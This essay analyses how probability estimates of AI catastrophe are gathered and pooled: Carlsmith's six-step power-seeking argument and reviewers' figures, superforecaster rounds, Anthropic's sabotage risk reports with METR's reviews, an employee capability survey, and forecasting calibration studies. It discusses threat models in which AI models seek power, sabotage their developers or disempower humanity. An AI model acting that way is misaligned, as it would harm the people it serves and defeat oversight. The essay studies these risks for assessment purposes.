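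1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them.
3. Difficulty: systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use.
4. Failures: some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion.
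5. Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result.
6. Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith (2021) published the reviews of his report, with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Twelve reviewers agreed to publication, two of them anonymously, and an economist declined. Carlsmith's own probabilities multiply to about 5%, an estimate he raised a year later.

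| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Difficulty | Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous academic | >99% | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
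| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | none | 95% | 95% for the last three steps together | | | >77% |
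| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest, a far wider spread than the example panel's. Treating ">77%" as 77% and "<0.001%" as 0.001% gives a median of 2.8%, a mean of 16.8% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.3%. Without Thorstad's estimate, the geometric mean of odds would be 3.4%.

The estimates for each step show disagreements that the totals hide. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrive at 2%, but Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070, while the engineer expects people to catch the problems before they do great damage. If both became certain that such systems could be built by then, Wallace's figure would rise to 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%. A year of rapid AI progress should therefore worry Wallace far more than the engineer.

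Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of his estimates for two steps, difficulty and disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each of them and kept his own figures for the rest, his total would be 0.7%. Readers who want to understand the gap between the two men's totals can focus on what they wrote about those steps.

Some reviewers gave totals that differ from the product of their step probabilities. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but he answered 65%, partly because he worried that splitting a risk into many steps makes people underestimate it. Garfinkel's total of 0.4% is the product of his steps, but he later wrote that he was surprised it was so small and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. A pooled estimate could have used either of Garfinkel's numbers as his honest opinion.

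The reviews weren't fully independent. Carlsmith added Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, so both reviewers could have read the earlier reviewers' figures. Reviewers also worked from Carlsmith's argument, which he had already divided into six steps. Soares and Lifland objected to this framing. They thought people should also ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive, since that question makes the risk look larger.

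### Twenty-one superforecasters on the same report

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put Carlsmith's questions to 21 superforecasters in September 2022. It classed ten of them as AI experts. Open Philanthropy paid for this round too. The forecasters first worked in isolation, and 18 gave a single number for the overall risk:

0.0%, 0.000002%, 0.000009%, 0.04%, 0.1% (three people), 0.2% (two), 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 5% (two), 7.7%, 12% and 15%.

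The other three wrote "less than 1%", "well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%". The last looks like two different answers, and their average would match neither.

| Group | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's reviewers | 0.00002% | 2.8% | 16.8% | above 77% |
| Superforecasters, first answers | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 15% |

Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, and it reopened them for final changes in May 2023. The median rose to 1%. More superforecasters had joined by then, so discussion may not explain the whole increase. The public spreadsheet gives everyone's first answers but only the medians of the final ones, so readers can't see who changed their answers or whether the spread narrowed.

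The medians for the separate steps are also misleading. They multiply to 0.9% in the first round, three times the median overall answer, and to 0.2% in the final round, a fifth of the median overall answer. A journalist who multiplied the published medians would have concluded that discussion made the group less worried, even though the median overall answer rose.

One superforecaster gave probabilities for six steps that multiply to 0.007%, but put the overall risk at 5%, about 700 times as high. Readers can't find out why, because this forecaster was one of four who declined to publish a review.

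Carlsmith published all this disagreement but wrote that he had moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he doubted how far to trust their track record on questions decades away, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he is. Those are reasonable grounds for moving so little, and readers can check them against the 17 published reviews.

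### Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic published its first risk report on a model's own misbehaviour, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as a rehearsal. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, would require something similar once a model crossed a certain threshold, which none had yet done. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions on its own and so contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not completely negligible".

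The report was published with two reviews, one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger for Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR. Both teams saw evidence that the public version leaves out. According to Anthropic (2025), its technical employees could also read the redacted passages, so other staff had the information they needed to write dissents if the company had invited them.

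METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades the reasoning and evidence for each main claim and states whether METR agrees. METR agreed with every conclusion about the level of risk and "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind them. It also examined the redactions and found them justified. METR describes the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later passage. Without a scale, readers can't tell whether METR thought the risk slightly higher than Anthropic did or just varied its wording.

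Much of the disagreement disappeared before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR published both counts, so readers can see that the text changed. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points in the meantime. But the two organisations had also discussed their conclusions repeatedly before either published them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached those conclusions separately.

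Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern they raised. They thought more time might have settled some of the disputes but chose to publish anyway. That was better than waiting until everyone could agree on one statement, a practice that hid the climate panel's disagreement. However, they didn't identify those concerns in their announcement, and a short reply to each would have shown readers where the two sides still differed.

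METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer were trying to game the review.

### METR's reviews of March and May 2026

In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the evidence available at release was good enough.

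Anthropic had meanwhile begun to publish reports on the whole company, which it expects to do every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, rates four kinds of risk:

| Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation that uses it | "Very low but not negligible" |
| AI automates research and development, and progress becomes dangerously fast | "Very low" |
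| Individuals or small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Better-resourced groups make new kinds | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The report rates both the risk that Anthropic adds and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. Covering both addresses the problem that five companies could each truthfully claim to add almost no risk. But the ratings are hard to compare because the second row leaves out the phrase "not negligible". Anthropic may consider that risk negligible, or the phrase may mean nothing in particular.

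METR reviewed the section on automated research. As METR describes it, Anthropic's argument ran roughly like this:

1. Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore far from automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

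METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises almost every step of Anthropic's argument. It argues that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the research topics could still speed up AI progress enormously. METR thinks AI research is probably an early indicator, but wanted an explicit argument for this. The opening claim rests mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR considers poor evidence.

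METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR nevertheless agreed with the claim, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

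METR published two versions of this review in May. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections, so it drops one significant and one minor issue. The significant issue was that Anthropic had counted a "no" for an employee who never directly answered the main survey question. The rest of METR's verdict didn't change, and METR recommended reading the original. Keeping the original public preserves a record of the criticism even if the developer fixes the error.

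### The staff survey behind a capability threshold

Anthropic surveyed its employees to help decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached the AI research threshold for ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic had done something similar for the previous model, Opus 4.5, whose system card (the long technical description published with each new model) also has a section on an "Internal model use survey".

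| Item | Opus 4.6 survey |
|---|---|
| People asked | 16 Anthropic employees |
| Main question | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it? |
| Lowest answer on offer | "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" |
| First answers | 11 people chose the lowest answer and five did not |
| After Anthropic contacted the five | 15 people below 50%, and one who never answered directly |
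| Anthropic's original summary | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" |

The scale alone makes the result nearly useless for estimating risk, because every member of the example panel, including the expert who estimated 40%, would have ticked "Unlikely". METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

The follow-up is a more serious problem for anyone who wants independent judgements, because Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers suggested a more capable model. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, and METR, which saw summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure. But some of the other 11, whom Anthropic did not contact, may have misread the question in the opposite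 direction. If an organiser questioned only the three members of the example panel with estimates above the median, and each then halved her estimate, the mean would fall from 7.7% to 3.9%, though nobody had asked the expert at 0.01% for his reasons.

The first answers deserved as much prominence as the final ones. If the five employees meant at least 50%, the average of all 16 was at least about 16%, even if the other 11 meant zero. Anthropic disclosed the five answers in the system card, but its risk report gave only the reassuring summary.

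Sixteen people is also a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 18% of the time. METR treated this as a minor issue. It was more worried that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work, as it had found in its experiments with software developers.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees saw ASL-4 in the title, read in the first line that their answers would be a main input to the decision, and found the key question in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Those who knew the company's plans could easily have guessed which answer was convenient for it.

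In his AI newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz was dismayed that Anthropic had gone ahead based on a staff survey, though he agreed with the decision and thought that other companies' systems were worse. Asking employees is reasonable, since they know the model better than most outsiders. But Anthropic could have learned far more from the same 16 people by asking each of them privately for a percentage, publishing all 16 answers and asking everyone for reasons.

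### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next report, published in August, has a formula for the risk from misalignment, which means roughly that a model does things a well-informed person would find unethical or contrary to its intended values. For each kind of misalignment, the formula multiplies

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

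Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic filled in the formula with words instead of numbers. It thinks hidden misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does is "very unlikely", and that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 0.1% to 5%, and the chance that people fail to prevent the catastrophe is 30% to 60%, the product of the two probabilities runs from 0.03% to 3%, a hundredfold range. Anthropic could have narrowed this range by asking a few named people for numbers.

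Anthropic's arguments supported a "very low" risk rating, but the company chose "low" because it was less certain than before. Mowshowitz objected to several of the arguments but still thought "low" was right.

Changes to the thresholds make it harder to compare this report with the last one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but panels using the old and new thresholds would be estimating different things, so the report should print estimates for both for at least one round.

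Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside review of these reports, but had not done so for the August one. That report contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which raised at least one concern that Mowshowitz shared. An organiser can use such a review to find gaps in an argument, but it can't replace an outside review, because Anthropic trained Claude.

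According to a report on Webull, Anthropic's updated policy requires the company to disclose any redactions and allows it to divide the review of the unredacted text among several outsiders. Dividing the review could bring in more expertise, but it could also mean that no outsider reads enough to estimate the overall risk.

### Independence, spread and the right to publish

| Document | Were estimates independent? | Can readers see the spread? | Could dissenters publish unedited? |
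|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Carlsmith's report | Partly. Late reviewers could read earlier ones | Yes, for every step | Apparently yes, with Carlsmith's replies alongside |
| Superforecasters | Yes, in the first round | Yes for first answers, no for final ones | Apparently yes, without their names |
| Anthropic's pilot report | No. Authors and reviewers revised their texts in several rounds | No. Verdicts are in words | Unclear. Both reviews appeared in public |
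| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | No. METR responded to Anthropic's conclusion | No | Unclear. METR published reviews of both versions |
| February 2026 section on automated research | No. Anthropic went back to five of the 16 employees | Only whether answers were below 50% | METR published unedited, but Anthropic could have stopped it |
| August 2026 report | No separate human estimates | No | The Trust had not requested an outside review |

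A reviewer's right to publish is the hardest to judge from outside. Anthropic made no redactions to METR's May review, but their agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the whole review. METR disclosed this and wants future agreements to allow only redactions. METR was also allowed to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if a veto had kept the review from being published. This helps protect against the suppression of a whole review, but it does less to stop a reviewer who knows about the veto from softening a sentence, which nobody outside can detect.

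METR could give its own probability without any new powers. Two or three of its staff could each write down a probability for a precisely worded event and leave it with an outsider before reading Anthropic's conclusion. Like the companies' reports, METR's Frontier Risk Report currently states its main findings in words rather than probabilities.

### Greenblatt's proposal for several outside groups

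Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post in favour of risk reports over safety cases, would have more than one outside group comment on each report. The groups should hold a wide range of views about AI risk. Any group could apply for a place, and would have to show three things:

- Serious interest, for example through a large deposit, many signatures or appointment by a government.
- No financial conflict. Members might have to promise to take no money from AI companies for five years.
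- Good enough security to keep the company's secrets.

The company could respond to the groups' comments before publication. Several groups would probably produce better dissents than METR alone. A sole reviewer has to settle its internal disagreements before it publishes, and it has a working relationship with the company to protect.

Greenblatt prefers risk reports that serve their readers more than their writers, for two reasons. First, people disagree so much about AI risk that a report helps them more by gathering the evidence than by presenting one company's argument for safety. Second, companies' safety policies are weak and vague, so readers learn little from a finding that a company complied with its own policy.

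Critics of risk reports want to keep the burden of proof on developers, who can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. The May review tests their objection, because METR found that Anthropic had not made its case but still agreed that the risk was very low. A strict believer in safety cases would have stopped after the first finding. Greenblatt wants developers to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and outsiders to object when that happens, but he doubts that a failed safety case would be enough to trigger strong action. METR's review supports him to some extent, because readers learned what METR believed about the risk as well as that the evidence was inadequate.

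Greenblatt would start with pilots in which the company can stop the reviewers' report from being shared, much like the terms METR accepted. He suggests the full version might begin once AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can do some entry-level technical jobs. Anthropic may be close to that point. According to The Next Web, it said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

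He also thinks managers might share less information within the company if they know that an outsider with full access could put it in a public report. A contract that settles who publishes what still can't make people write down their doubts.

The proposal would include interviews with employees about the risks they see, but it doesn't ask anyone for a probability. The interviewer could easily add this by asking each employee the same question, collecting a written figure before any discussion, and printing the answers next to those of the outside groups. With 16 employees and three outside groups, readers would have 19 numbers to compare and could see whether the employees building the models are less worried than the outside groups.

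## Whether pooled forecasts are better calibrated: evidence from resolved questions

Nobody will be able to score the forecasts of Carlsmith's reviewers for decades, so researchers have tested pooling on questions that resolve within days or months, many of them about politics. People who say that pooling works may mean that the pool beats its average member, beats its best member, or is calibrated. An arithmetic mean always beats its average member but only sometimes beats its best, and it is often miscalibrated until someone corrects it using past results.

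### Why the mean beats its average member

Suppose three forecasters give 60%, 70% and 95% to an event, and it happens. Their mean is 75%.

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1600 | 0.0225 |
| 70% | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| Average of the three rows | 0.0842 | 0.0217 |
| The mean forecast, 75% | 0.0625 | 0 |

The mean's squared error, 0.0625, is exactly 0.0842 minus 0.0217, the same relation that held for the example panel's Brier scores. To see why, let p be one forecaster's probability, m the mean and y the outcome. Since p − y = (p − m) + (m − y), squaring gives

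(p − y)² = (p − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(p − m)(m − y).

The distances p − m add up to zero across the forecasters, so the last term disappears from the average. What remains is

squared error of the mean = average squared error − spread,

where the spread is the average of (p − m)².

The mean forecast therefore scores better than the members do on average, whether or not the event happens, unless everyone gives the same forecast. But it can still score worse than most members. If the event doesn't happen, the mean scores 0.563 and the members average 0.584, yet two of the three members beat the mean. The guarantee also doesn't cover other pooling rules. If the event happens, the median of 70% scores 0.09, which is worse than the members' average. If it doesn't, the geometric mean of odds, which gives 80%, scores 0.64 and is also worse than the average.

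The mean can still be poorly calibrated, because averaging can't remove an error that all the members share. Suppose the same three people give the same three answers for 100 events, and only 40 happen. The mean is then 35 percentage points too high, yet its Brier score of 0.363 is still better than the members' average score of 0.384. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than both.

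Critics deny that the formula recommends disagreement for its own sake. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains that changing one forecast usually changes the other terms as well. If the forecaster at 70% had said 20%, the spread would have more than quadrupled, but the mean's squared error would have risen from 0.063 to 0.174. Douven also cites forecasting data in which crowds with a wider spread made larger errors, and large studies of professional forecasters in which the crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen member was often modest. Pooling benefits from weak correlation between members' errors, which is not the same as a wide spread of forecasts.

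### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 participants and the second with 1,648, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Some traded on prediction markets, and the others stated probabilities. The 199 questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants could update their forecasts until a question closed. They earned a flat fee, so being accurate brought them status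 but no extra money.

The project randomly assigned participants to two kinds of help:

- Training: a 45-minute module that taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.
- Teams: groups of up to 25 people in the first year and 15 in the second, who shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. Each member still made her own forecast.

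After the first year, the project named its 60 best performers, the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams. The table gives average scores in the second year for questions that were open for at least a month. The scores are a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question it is double the usual score, so always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
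|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. Training had a smaller effect, and in the first week trained team members did slightly worse than untrained ones. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that, over all four years, training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. This makes training worthwhile for a risk report's organiser, who could train the whole panel in a morning.

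In the first year, the project also included forecasters who worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. They did better than those who saw no one else's forecasts and worse than team members, who could also see each other's reasons. This supports letting panel members exchange arguments as well as numbers after their first private estimates.

*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters did not slip back towards the average in either of two successive years, as they would have if their earlier results had been luck. Talent may not be the whole explanation, though, because superforecasters also made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The project also had no comparable group of top performers outside the elite teams, so nobody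 can tell how much of the improvement came from working with other good forecasters.

All these scores belong to individuals. They help an organiser find and prepare good panel members, but they don't measure what pooling adds.

One question shows how forecasters can all miss the same event. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. No average of those forecasts would have been much better, though starting at 20% was reasonable and one surprise doesn't show that anyone was badly calibrated.

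Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%. Critics have replied that the pool in this comparison consisted mostly of thousands of ordinary forecasters. If they are right, the result is better evidence for pooling than for selecting talented forecasters.

### Comparing simple and adjusted pools

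The project's individual forecasters were somewhat overconfident. When they said 100% early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time. Yet Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that the averages of their forecasts were underconfident and that extremising improved them.

Baron and colleagues were puzzled that extremising also improved the median, because random errors near 0% or 100% shouldn't affect it. They attribute the improvement to hedging by forecasters who know they lack evidence, so the best exponent for the median measures how much those forecasters hedged. An exponent of 1.5 would mean that forecasters had shrunk their log odds to two thirds of what all the evidence together would justify. In later data, the researchers also found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably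 because the original forecasts had been much too extreme.

Extremising each forecast before averaging did worse than averaging first and then extremising, partly because it makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% more extreme.

The project's best algorithm combined extremising with giving more weight to forecasters with certain characteristics and less weight to older forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) examines what different methods contribute by dividing forecasting errors into three parts: bias that pushes everyone in the same direction, random noise, and missing information. It uses four years of the project's data, limited to yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days.

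"Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators" found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information that only some forecasters had.

Among simple rules, the median has often done better than the mean. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares them on tournament questions, using the first 30 forecasts if all arrived within two weeks of the question's opening, and finds that the median generally had the better Brier score. On Metaculus, the median and the average of log odds have also beaten the average of probabilities. A crowd of volunteers probably includes some careless outliers, which have little effect on the median. That is a weaker reason to use the median for seven chosen experts, who can be asked to explain an unusual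 answer.

The tournament results also don't give an organiser an exponent to copy. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post about pooling rules, warns that the exponent gives the analyst an extra number to choose. Metaculus forecasts appear to have been underconfident in the past, so an exponent above 1 would look good there whether or not it suited other questions.

Theory offers only limited help. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows, for a model in which forecasters hold different information, that a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to harm. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) confirms that extremising away from 50% is appropriate only for events that happen half the time, so for other events an organiser needs a different starting point from which to extremise.

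An organiser who doesn't know the panel's shared starting point could estimate it by also asking each member to predict the others' average forecast. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* uses these predictions to estimate the starting point and then moves the pooled forecast away from it. The method needs no past data and improved calibration in experiments. Adding the question would take almost no effort, though a risk report should give the adjusted figure alongside the plain mean.

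Comparisons of pooling rules also depend on how a study scores them. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, apply several rules to forecasts of 30% and 80% and get results from 55% to 86%. All of these results make the event more likely than not, so the rules would score the same in a study that counted only correct yes-or-no calls. The difference would still matter a great deal to a company with a risk limit.

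### Polls and prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Observers usually read a price of 62 cents as a 62% probability. The price is therefore a pooled estimate in which people who bet more have more influence.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared markets with "prediction polls", in which people simply state their probabilities, in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 of the tournament's participants to one method or the other, for 261 events over two seasons. The results depended on how the researchers combined the poll answers:

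| Poll forecasts | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple mean | The market was more accurate in both seasons |
| Team forecasts with more weight on recent answers and better forecasters, then recalibrated | The poll was more accurate |

The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. The winning polls also used teams, so the statistics don't account for all of the advantage. According to Penn Today, the comparison left out the superforecasters, so they can't explain the result.

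A panel for a risk report can make little use of these methods. Giving more weight to recent answers requires a stream of updates, weighting by performance requires a track record for each forecaster, and recalibration requires many similar questions with known outcomes. A panel that answers one question twice has none of these, so its pooled estimate is closer to the simple mean that did worse than the market.

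Market prices miss information too. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people both trade on geopolitical events and state their probabilities. They found that combining the stated probabilities with the prices was significantly more accurate than using the prices alone. The traders evidently knew things that their trades had not conveyed.

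### When a pool beats its best member

In the example of three forecasters, the one who said 95% scored 25 times better than the mean. We know she was the best only because the event happened. Even if all forecasters were equally skilled, one would get the best score by luck. For a fair test, we have to pick the best forecaster before the questions resolve.

A pool can pass that test if its members' errors partly cancel and the weaker members aren't too weak. Suppose the better of two forecasters has errors with a variance of 1, the other has errors with a variance of k, and the correlation between their errors is r. If neither is biased, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of

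(1 + k + 2r√k)/4.

The average beats the better forecaster when this is below 1, which requires k to be less than 3 when r is 0, less than 1.7 when r is 0.5, and less than 1.1 when r is 0.9. People who read the same evidence therefore have to be almost equally good for their average to beat the better one's forecast.

Douven describes ample evidence that crowds beat their average member, but only "some" that they beat their best member. In his own test, which used language models as forecasters, pools with weights fitted to earlier questions beat every member. Equal weights may fall short because some forecasters are consistently better than others. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants in the tournament and found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". When organisers can identify the best forecasters from their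 record, they can do better by pooling a selected group than by pooling everyone.

For the risk of an AI catastrophe, an organiser has no comparable track record for identifying the most accurate panel member. Pooling is therefore a sensible way to avoid relying on the least accurate member alone, even if one member later proves more accurate than the pool.

### Calibration in 429,000 market contracts

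As Ranjan and Gneiting proved, averaging calibrated forecasts that differ spoils their calibration, but a record of past outcomes can show how to repair it. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example about forecasting rain, over a period divided into three equal parts:

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Expert 2 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
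| Average | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Share of days with rain | 67% | 0% | 67% |

Both experts are calibrated, because it rains on a third of the days when either says 33% and on two thirds of the days when either says 67%. But it never rains when their average is 33%. Someone could correct the average using a record of both experts' forecasts and the weather, but not from today's two numbers alone.

The largest recent study of real pooled forecasts is about markets. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For each subject and time before the outcome, he estimated how far the log odds implied by prices had to be stretched to match what happened. A slope of 1 means that the prices were about right. A higher slope means that they were too close to 50%, and a lower one that they were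 too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | Under 1 hour before | 1–2 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

The slope is the exponent that would correct the price by extremising, ignoring any general tilt towards yes or no. A political contract at 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponds to a probability of about 83%. A weather contract at 70 cents in the last hour corresponds to about 64%, so extremising that price would make it worse. Political prices were also underconfident on Polymarket, which fits the tournament result that averages of geopolitical forecasts were too close to 50%.

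Giving more weight to people who risk more money didn't solve the problem. On Kalshi, the slope for political trades was 1.19 for single contracts but 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. This pattern did not appear reliably on Polymarket, and Le doesn't claim to know its cause. He also estimates that about half of the variation in the slopes is statistical noise, so the individual figures in the table are imprecise.

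The evidence for correcting a pool's calibration therefore comes from subjects with many resolved questions, most of which covered days or months. The longest question in the Good Judgment Project's first two years stayed open for 418 days. Le also left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, while five of the example panel's seven answers are below 5%. A developer that applied the political slope of 1.83 would cut the panel's median from 1% to 0.02% by extrapolating below the prices used to estimate the slope.

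## Forecasts about AI and about rare catastrophes

Most of the evidence on pooling comes from questions that resolved within months, while a panel on AI catastrophe has to estimate small probabilities of events that may be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that includes Philip Tetlock, has run several of the largest studies of such estimates. Some of its shorter-term questions have now resolved, and on AI progress the experts and the superforecasters were wrong in the same direction, an error that pooling can't remove.

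### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part in a tournament on the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they were rewarded both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament had four stages:

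1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Experts discussed the questions with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters.
3. Experts and superforecasters worked together in mixed teams.
4. Each team read another team's arguments and revised its forecasts.

The final medians for the period to 2100 were:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
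| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, although the institute paid them to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not change either side's views much.

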